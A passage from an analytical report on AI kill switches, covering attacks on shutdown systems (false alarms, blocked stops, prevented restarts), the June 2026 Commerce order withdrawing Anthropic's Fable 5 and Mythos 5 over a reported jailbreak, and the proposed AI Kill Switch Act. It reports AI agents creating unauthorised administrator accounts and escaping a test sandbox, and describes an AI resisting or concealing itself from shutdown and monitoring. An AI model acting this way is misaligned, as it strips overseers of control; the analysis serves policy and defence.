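A supplier can shut a system down by misusing authority it already has. Iwona Zubrzycka-Wasil of Poland's state audit office describes a second Polish railway case in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*. Trains that had been through a rival firm's workshop would not run, although they were in working order. The firm hired hackers, who found instructions in the control software that would immobilise a train under certain conditions, such as after more than ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. They suspected the manufacturer, which had lost the maintenance contract. The auditors did not investigate, and Zubrzycka-Wasil presents this as a suspicion. If the hackers were right, the stop worked as the manufacturer intended, and no check for stolen credentials would have caught it.

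### Raising a false alarm

An attacker who cannot steal the authority to order a shutdown may be able to get its rightful holder to use it. The command will then carry a valid signature, or as many as threshold authorisation requires, and will appear in the logs as a legitimate action by an official.

One way to attack a shared shutdown mechanism is to plant evidence against an innocent system. In July, Hugging Face took days to learn whose models had attacked it, even though nobody had tried to mislead it. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen account to break into a company with developer A's models and leaves files that point to developer B. Under pressure, the victim may ask for B's models to be stopped, or for every developer's if the evidence is confusing enough. Supporters of a universal switch think it is most useful when the evidence is this unclear.

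An attacker may also succeed by flooding the staff with false alarms. Under OpenAI's half-hour rule, even unconvincing alarms will force a pause if there are more than the staff can disprove in time. If each check takes one person 20 minutes and three people are on duty, a fourth simultaneous alert is enough. OpenAI can accept that risk because the rule protects research and a needless pause wastes some computing time. If the same rule applied to a switch covering hospitals and banks, an attacker could cause an outage with a handful of fake alerts. Requiring somebody to confirm an alert before anything stops would instead help an attacker hide a real intrusion among false alerts.

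Automating the decision, as OpenAI hopes to do for the most severe cases, removes the queue but also the person who might have noticed that the evidence looked odd. The attacker then only has to get misleading evidence past a program, and any input that works once may work again until somebody changes the program.

### Blocking a genuine stop

In 2017, intruders attacked the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Such plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that halts the process when it detects dangerous conditions. The intruders' malware, Triton, targeted those controllers. US prosecutors have charged a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, alleging in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that he and others designed Triton to make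 the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. No court has tested the charges.

The plan failed safely. Twice, the controllers' check of their own code failed and they shut the refinery down. Threatpost, citing the energy news outlet E&E News, reported shutdowns on August 4 at a refinery run by Petro Rabigh, but Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that nobody had confidently identified the company.

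Their study for the research organisation MITRE finds that several ordinary lapses contributed to the attack. The intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. The owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest, and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. After the first shutdown, the technicians who supported the safety system did not recognise the attack. The owner called in security specialists only after repeated failures, and they found the intruders.

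Triton shows why the holder of a kill switch needs independent confirmation that a stop has worked. If the malware had worked as prosecutors say its makers intended, operators would have seen normal readings from a safety system that could no longer act. Someone who stops an AI agent and relies on the same software to confirm the stop could be misled in the same way. A separate measurement, such as network traffic or the machine's power use, is harder to fake. Jeffries and colleagues similarly recommend that factories back up the programmable safety system with physical protection such as pressure relief valves, which have no software to infect.

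The refinery was lucky that its controllers fail closed, but an attacker who wants an outage can exploit the same design. Control Room also fails closed, so anyone who can crash it can halt OpenAI's research without any credentials. The Kill-ASI proposal's regular "All-OK" message would extend this weakness to every device on Earth, since jamming the message would shut devices down as effectively as stealing the key. A fail-open design protects against that attacker but lets another keep a malicious agent running by blocking the stop signal, so neither design stops both. Failing closed is clearly the better choice for a research cluster. But if hospitals, banks and power grids shared a fail-closed switch, an attacker who only broke the channel could do more harm than the AI system the switch was meant to stop.

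An AI agent can attack the system that is supposed to stop it. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to halt it. The op-ed treats this as science fiction, but a milder version had already happened when OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts that responders later had to find and delete. The agents never locked OpenAI out, but a kill switch that shares accounts or servers with the agents it controls gives them a way to reach it.

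### Preventing the restart

The attack on Viasat had a second part, which the company did not reveal until 2023. As staff tried to reconnect customers, the intruders flooded the servers that modems contact to join the network, sending more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. The servers were too busy to answer, so modems that had lost their connection could not get it back. When Viasat found a way to block the flood, the attackers targeted particular terminals and tried to keep them offline. The flooding went on for several weeks.

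The modems were also hard to restore. Viasat wrote that a factory reset could fully restore them, but the UK government quotes the company as saying that tens of thousands were beyond repair. Whichever account is right, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors by the end of March, five weeks after the attack.

Restarting a hosted AI model should be easier, provided the shutdown did nothing irreversible, because the provider can restore access from its own servers without sending anything to people's homes. A mechanism that deletes an AI system's data, like the one in the Kill-ASI proposal, would let anyone who misused it do lasting damage.

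The attacker can also exploit the rule that a restart needs more authority than a stop, and may need to control the switch for only a minute to cause an outage of days. The rule makes sense on an escalator, where the person with the key is in the building and nobody is trying to prevent a restart. After a false stop of many organisations' AI systems, officials would first have to make sure the danger was over, and each new false alarm would delay them. An attacker could also delete or lock the credentials needed for the restart. Even without further interference, thousands of customers reconnecting at the same moment could overload a provider, much as the flood overloaded Viasat.

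### The backdoor argument

CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch is the same kind of backdoor as the one in the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted calls and data, but each transmission carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that gave the government a guaranteed way to decrypt it. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw in the access field. The piece argues that a backdoor is a deliberate vulnerability that attackers know exists, and that defenders have to guard it for as long as the system runs and will usually lose.

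In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could forge the access field, so that the chip still encrypted but the government could not use the field to decrypt. The article describes this flaw as one that let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor, but it let users escape official control and did not let outsiders seize that control. The closest equivalent for a kill switch is an AI system that passes every inspection but cannot be stopped.

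*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists and security specialists, made the argument more fully when American and British officials were again asking for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. It gave three main reasons against such access. Guaranteed access would reverse good practice, such as destroying keys after use so that a later theft exposes nothing. It would make systems more complex and therefore more likely to have flaws. It would also concentrate keys in places that attackers would work very hard to reach.

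The first reason doesn't really apply to shutdown, because a stop command does not require anyone to keep old secrets. The other two do. A mechanism that many companies' systems must obey needs common formats, keys or procedures, and each creates new opportunities for error. The Viasat attack shows how much an attacker can do with a single well-placed credential.

One reply is that a kill switch threatens availability, meaning whether a system works, but not secrecy. CyberScoop's article concedes this difference, which is substantial. Someone who steals a decryption key can read messages for years, including old ones, without anyone noticing, whereas the first use of a stolen stop key reveals the theft, and the owner can then replace the key and restore service.

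But an attacker may need to use the mechanism only once. The attack on Viasat came an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. Ending the outage a week later would not have undone that. The harm from an outage depends on what relies on the system, and the article's concern is that banks, power grids and water systems are starting to rely on AI agents. Confidential information may also be at risk. A universal switch needs some way of detecting trouble, and a central detector that watched many companies' agents would have to see some of their work. Anyone who broke into the detector could read what it collected.

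A stronger reply is that the supposed backdoor already exists. Developers control the servers that run their hosted models and can refuse any request. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026, before Congress had required a switch. Lee and colleagues, who looked for ways to halt agents from outside, accept that a provider's own intervention works reliably. An attacker who takes over a developer's control plane can therefore already cause an outage. A law that requires each developer to keep, test and guard that ability adds little for the attacker to target. It might even help, since a company that must prove it can stop every copy has to find out where the copies are, which OpenAI had trouble doing in July.

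A shared shutdown credential makes it much more likely that an attacker could stop every developer's systems at once. Suppose five developers each have their own credential, and each credential has a 1% chance per year of being stolen and used maliciously. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five developers are stopped in the same year is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one equally well-guarded credential, that chance rises to one in a hundred. The average number of developers stopped per year is 0.05 in both cases.

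They would not be fully independent, because developers rent from the same clouds and buy the same security products, so the real gap is smaller. The gap still matters a great deal to the bank, because its harness can keep payments going by switching models when one developer's model stops, but has nothing to switch to when all five stop. A shared credential would also attract more capable thieves than any of the separate ones, though its owners could spend more on protecting it.

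The backdoor argument is therefore a strong objection to a common interface through which one party can stop all developers' models, but a weak objection to a duty on each developer to be able to stop its own. The AI Kill Switch Act falls between the two. The government would issue an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so no outsider would hold a technical key. But an attacker could forge the order, and staff would have to decide whether a message demanding an immediate shutdown really came from the government while under legal pressure to comply.

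## What a wide shutdown costs when it is mistaken or too broad

A shared switch can do great damage even if nobody attacks it. An official may misread the evidence, a programmer may write a faulty rule, or the response may be much broader than a real danger requires. An owner that wrongly stops its own agent bears most of the loss and can reverse the decision itself. If the stop covers many owners, they all lose service at the same time and have to wait for somebody else to restore it.

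### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause disables several components that were meant to back one another up. If a plant's two cooling pumps draw power from the same line, losing that line stops both.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that twenty trust domains each have their own switch, and that each switch independently has a 2% chance a year of wrongly stopping its domain. The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance that all twenty domains stop is 0.02²⁰, which is practically zero. Now suppose the domains share one switch, and its operators take so much more care that it has only a 0.2% chance a year of misfiring. The expected number of domains wrongly stopped falls from 0.4 a year to 0.04.

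Twenty simultaneous stops could be far more than twenty times as bad as one, although that count makes them only twenty times as bad. If one hospital loses its triage assistant, ambulances can divert to the next hospital and the supplier can send its engineers, but if twenty lose it in the same hour, there may be nowhere to divert to and too few engineers. A simple model of this has the loss grow with the square of the number of domains stopped at once, so one stop is a loss of 1 unit and twenty together are a loss of 400.

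The shared switch then has an expected loss of 0.002 × 400, or 0.8 units a year. The expected loss for the separate switches is the variance of the number stopped plus the square of the average number stopped, or 0.392 + 0.16, which is about 0.55 units a year.

| | Twenty separate switches | One shared switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year | 33% | 0.2% |
| Chance that all twenty domains stop | practically nil | 0.2% |
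| Expected number of domains stopped | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Expected loss if it grows with the square | 0.55 | 0.8 |

The calculation assumes that every stop lasts equally long and that separate stops in the same year happen at the same time. The second assumption favours the shared switch, because the expected loss from separate stops would be only 0.4 if they never overlapped.

Fairly small changes reverse the result. With the other figures unchanged, any one of these would make the shared switch do better: its probability of misfiring is below about 0.14% a year, twelve or fewer domains share it, or the loss grows more slowly than about the 1.86th power of the number of domains stopped. Nobody has measured that exponent for AI systems, so the example can't settle which design is better. It does show that a switch can misfire a tenth as often as the switches it replaces and still do more damage.

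The advantage of separate switches also depends on the switches failing independently, which may be the least realistic assumption. Twenty owners might all believe the same false alarm or buy the same faulty detector. If a shared cause like these had even a 0.06% chance each year of wrongly stopping all twenty systems, the advantage would disappear. Owners who want protection from shared failures therefore need separate evidence as well as separate switches.

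A common-mode failure disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers on July 19, 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that runs deep inside the operating system and watches for intruders. That morning the company sent out new detection rules that relied on 21 input values, while the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have touched and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

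The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them belonged to large organisations that ran essential services. Nobody had ordered a shutdown, so a rule about who may order one would not have helped. The failure crossed so many trust domains because their owners had all let one supplier change software on their machines. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates to a small group of machines before the rest. The operator of a universal switch could likewise rehearse a shutdown on a few domains first, but in a real emergency that trial would use up the time the switch is meant to save.

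### How much evidence a stop needs

A wider shutdown causes more harm, so it needs stronger evidence. By the earlier comparison of harms, a shutdown is justified when the probability that the danger is real exceeds the harm the shutdown would cause divided by the harm it would avert.

Suppose stopping a domain costs $5 million, and the stop would avert $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. Stopping one domain is then worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 0.5% (5 ÷ 1,000). Stopping twenty domains to avert the same harm costs $100 million, which raises the threshold to 10%. A single credible but unconfirmed warning might meet the first threshold but fall well short of the second. If the cost grows with the square of the number of domains stopped, as in the example above, stopping twenty costs $2 billion. Even certainty that the danger is real would not justify that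 stop, because it would cost more than the harm it averts.

Only the harm that a shutdown would prevent counts in its favor, and that may be little if an attacker can switch to another model. The harm a shutdown causes also depends on how long it lasts. Pausing a service for two hours while staff check a report may do so little harm that weak evidence is enough, but keeping it off for two weeks needs a better reason. An official may therefore be right to stop a system on the first day but wrong to keep it off on the tenth, even if there is no new evidence.

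### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made a decision of this kind about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that had been released on June 9 and were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

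Officials were already uneasy about who had access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without needing a threat. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and on June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised it almost by chance, during a call with the White House about something else.

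The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use Mythos 5 or Fable, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its engineers went to Washington that weekend, but talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on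 June 30, and Fable returned to the public on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company that it needs an export licence, without making a public rule. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

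The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Neither explains why the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including those of close allies.

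The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But it is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

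Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument Commerce might make in reply, which rests on distillation. A rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The essay doubts this, because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

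No court has ruled on the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Some senior officials outside Commerce did take part in the calls with Anthropic, but the procedure did not require anyone to estimate how much the stop would harm the people who relied on the models.

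### Why everyone lost access

The order did not cover American users, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company risked prosecution if it let one of them through by mistake, whereas it would lose only business and goodwill by wrongly excluding an American. It therefore shut off a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

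If the operator can't identify the individual targets of a shutdown, it has to stop the smallest group it can identify that is sure to contain them all. In the running example, a court might order the developer to cut off agents that handle stolen money. If the developer's records show only which company holds each account, it would have to stop every agent the bank runs. If the bank had bought access through a reseller, the developer might see only the reseller's account and have to cut off all the reseller's customers.

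Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic had been unable to separate users by nationality, but now it only had to know which organisation an account belonged to. Its own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again, including any engineers needed to repair the safeguards. Fable had no comparable list of customers, and it stayed off until Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether.

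Anthropic may have had more than one reason to shut off everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that shutting down access may also serve a political purpose, but does not say what it is. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept the service running for companies that could vouch for their staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make the next order of this kind narrower. But to sort every user by nationality, a developer has to collect and protect proof of identity from all of them, and a government could then much more easily order it to exclude particular nationalities.

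### The disputed jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account in a post on X the weekend after the order. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear what evidence supported the suspicion, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised it with the company.

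Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and complained that officials had described it only verbally. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. By the day of the order, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and over the next two weeks it tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

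Anthropic ran those tests while it was trying to have the order lifted, so they are not independent. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, has described the Amazon report in more detail than any other outside expert. She writes in Luta's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable refused a direct request to look for security flaws but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She considered this normal defensive work. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and had served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

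Both sides agree that the underlying model is dangerous. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The two sides disagree about whether the jailbreak reached the dangerous abilities. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards within days of its release, foreign adversaries could too. On this view, the flaws Fable had found mattered less than the evidence that its safeguards could fail.

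Anthropic's answer depends on how it had set the classifiers, which blocked many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A user who gets past only the outer edge of that margin gets help only with a harmless task. Anthropic says the reported jailbreaks were all of this kind, and that by June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who assessed such risks for the government, but neither the department nor the centre has published an assessment supporting the order.

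On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the jailbreak itself. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable prevented almost none of that harm. The government could still have been right to fear a wider jailbreak soon afterwards, or to act on intelligence it has not released. To justify the order on those grounds, officials would have needed some estimate of how likely the danger was and how much of it would remain if attackers used another model. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites evidence that the gap was small. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to show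 which model was better, and Mythos 5 may be more capable than the version the institute tested.

### Who paid for the stop

Reports of the damage are plentiful but mostly lack figures. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. He did not say how many, and no report identifies a patient whom the shutdown harmed. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so users could fall back on an older one. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations had time to build it into essential work. A similar shutdown a year after release could do much more harm.

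Legion made the most specific customer complaint. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic could have kept Americans connected. In its lawsuit, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said it had instantly lost its main tool for developing software and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion wrote that to persuade a judge, and it dropped the case before anyone tested the claim.

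Security specialists objected that the order hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, writes that Mozilla's engineers had fixed 271 bugs in one release of Firefox after an early version of Mythos found them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that some allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and that they lost access along with everyone else.

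This loss may have been limited. Krikorian also reports that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched only 97. If patching is the bottleneck, nineteen days without a tool for finding flaws may have delayed few fixes. But the models can also help write patches, so the order may have slowed that work too.

A shutdown may damage trust for longer than the outage lasts. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects careful buyers to pay for backup suppliers, divide their work between several companies and hesitate before using American models for critical tasks. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. A week before the order, the White House had shown the same concern in a national security memorandum, which told agencies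 to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knew and approved.

Some of those buyers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no American official can recall. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face would use against its intruder in July. Critics such as Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argue that the shutdown helped Chinese competitors gain ground. No study has yet measured how many customers moved. Backup suppliers cost extra, but a bank that can switch models is also better protected against the next outage, whatever causes it.

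### The tiered return

About 100 vetted American institutions regained Mythos 5 under the letter of June 26. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, and did not explain how Anthropic had dealt with the risk or what other organisations had to do to join. Foreign partners waited longest. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for defenders abroad on July 1, when Fable was back in general use around the world, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

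Anthropic trained a new classifier for the restored Fable and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic's description partly supports her prediction.

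Maldonado takes the settlement as proof that narrower options existed all along. The argument is persuasive for Mythos 5. Anthropic had only ever given it to selected organisations, so Commerce could have approved a list of them on June 12 instead of two weeks later. The argument is weaker for Fable, because the new classifier did not exist when the order arrived. Officials who believed the danger was urgent would have had to leave the model running while Anthropic built it, or accept a narrower temporary restriction, such as blocking all cybersecurity requests.

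### Let's Encrypt's partial revocation

In 2020 another operator, Let's Encrypt, was required to revoke millions of certificates at once, and it revoked only some of them. Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that issues free certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Before issuing one, it must check a public record in which a domain's owner can name the organisations allowed to issue certificates for that domain. On February 29, its engineers confirmed a bug in this check. When a certificate covered several domains, the software could check one of them several times and skip the others.

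The bug affected about three million live certificates, 2.6% of the total. Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all within five days. But many website owners had not yet installed a replacement, and if their certificates were revoked, visitors might see a security warning or be unable to reach their sites.

By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked about 1.7 million certificates that their owners had already replaced, which caused those owners almost no disruption. It also revoked 445 certificates for domains whose records barred it from issuing them, since these were the most likely to be illegitimate. It left more than a million others in place because it judged that breaking so many websites would do more harm than the bug. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the remaining ones would soon expire.

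These choices closely match the evidence threshold. Let's Encrypt revoked certificates on slight suspicion when doing so would disrupt almost nothing, but required a specific sign that something was wrong when revocation might break a website. Delaying the remaining revocations broke an industry rule and would have left some websites exposed if attackers had been exploiting the bug.

Let's Encrypt could be selective because it had a list of every faulty certificate and could check which ones websites were still using. Anthropic had no comparable information about its users' nationality. It also had much less freedom to decide for itself, because it would have risked criminal penalties for not complying, whereas Let's Encrypt risked its standing with browser makers when it missed the deadline. An operator facing criminal penalties cannot safely leave part of a shutdown undone, even if completing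 it would do more harm than good, so the official who writes the order has to weigh that harm beforehand.

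## Who may order a shutdown, and how the power can be abused

The right to order an AI system's shutdown is separate from the technical ability to carry it out. The Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 without access to Anthropic's servers. Better security would not have limited that power, so protection against its misuse has to come from the law that grants it. Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

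### Eight questions

Suppose a minister could order the developer in the running example to stop the model on which the hospital, the bank and the grid operator depend. The law granting this power would have to answer eight questions:

1. What event allows an order? "A threat to national security" gives the minister far more freedom than "an agent has broken into a computer".
2. How strong must the evidence be, and who checks it?
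3. What may the order cover: one account, one model, or everything the company runs?
4. Who decides, and does anyone outside the minister's control have to agree?
5. Who receives notice, and how early? Ten minutes might be enough for the grid operator to hand scheduling back to its staff.
6. Who can overturn the order, and does the model stay off in the meantime?
7. When does the order lapse if nobody renews it?
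8. Who decides that the model may restart, and by what test?

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. A vague trigger, for example, is less dangerous if the order lapses after two days, because the minister must soon justify it again. But even a precise trigger gives little protection if nobody outside the ministry ever sees the evidence.

### How officials could misuse the power

Suspicions of political retaliation are hard to prove, because an official who wants to punish a company can usually point to a real security problem. Rozenshtein describes why some people saw the June order as retaliation. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company was still fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the exclusion had been right. The government reportedly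 had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this shows that the order was retaliation, since officials did have a report of a jailbreak. But the department had published no standard for such orders that outsiders could use to judge this one.

An order can also favour a competitor, since customers who lose one developer's model will turn to another's. A rival could prompt an order by supplying alarming evidence, even without influence over the official. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model has vulnerabilities, as all software does, and asks whether the government can now shut down an American laboratory whenever anyone reports one. In June the report came from Amazon, which also sells AI models. But Amazon had a large investment in Anthropic at risk, and nobody has shown that it meant to harm the company.

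A government could use the same power to coerce foreign customers, for example by threatening to cut off a country's hospitals during a trade dispute. The June order excluded foreign nationals as a class, but there is no public evidence that officials used it to extract concessions.

A shutdown mechanism that can block one kind of use while the rest continues protects hospitals and banks from needless outages, but it also gives censors a better tool. If an official who wanted to suppress discussion of a protest turned off the whole model, everyone would notice. Blocking only the requests that mention the protest would be much harder to notice.

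### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

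These conditions might not cover some of the systems that prompted the bill. If the revenue test is read to count only a model's own revenue from the previous year, Fable 5, which was released in June, would not have qualified when the jailbreak came to light. If the test also counts Anthropic's revenue from its other large models, Fable 5 would have qualified. The bill may also exclude the research model behind most of the July intrusion, which OpenAI never offered to customers, and companies that publish a model's weights without hosting it.

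The Secretary could close these gaps when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small firms, national security, what the systems can do, how developers release their weights, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. This open-ended list makes favouritism possible. A Secretary could set the revenue threshold just below one company's figure and just above its rival's, though this would require a formal rule, which is harder to disguise than a private letter.

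### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
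- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the unintended conduct has to cause harm. If the bank's payments agent hid one failed transfer from its monitoring software, that would seem to count as concealment. Nobody knows how often such incidents happen, but a model with millions of users could produce many of them. If most large developers have had a covered incident, the trigger hardly limits the Secretary, who can choose which company to pursue and could use that choice to retaliate.

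The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and developers would do less of it if any alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the July intrusion at Hugging Face began in a structured test. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was exempt, and the Secretary could reply that the exemption ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment but does not define other structured testing, so either argument might succeed.

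*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both that intrusion and the Fable dispute. The bill fits the intrusion poorly, perhaps because the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects anyone outside it. The bill also fits the Fable dispute poorly, because officials feared that users could get past the model's safeguards, not that the model had escaped its developer's control.

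### What the Secretary could order

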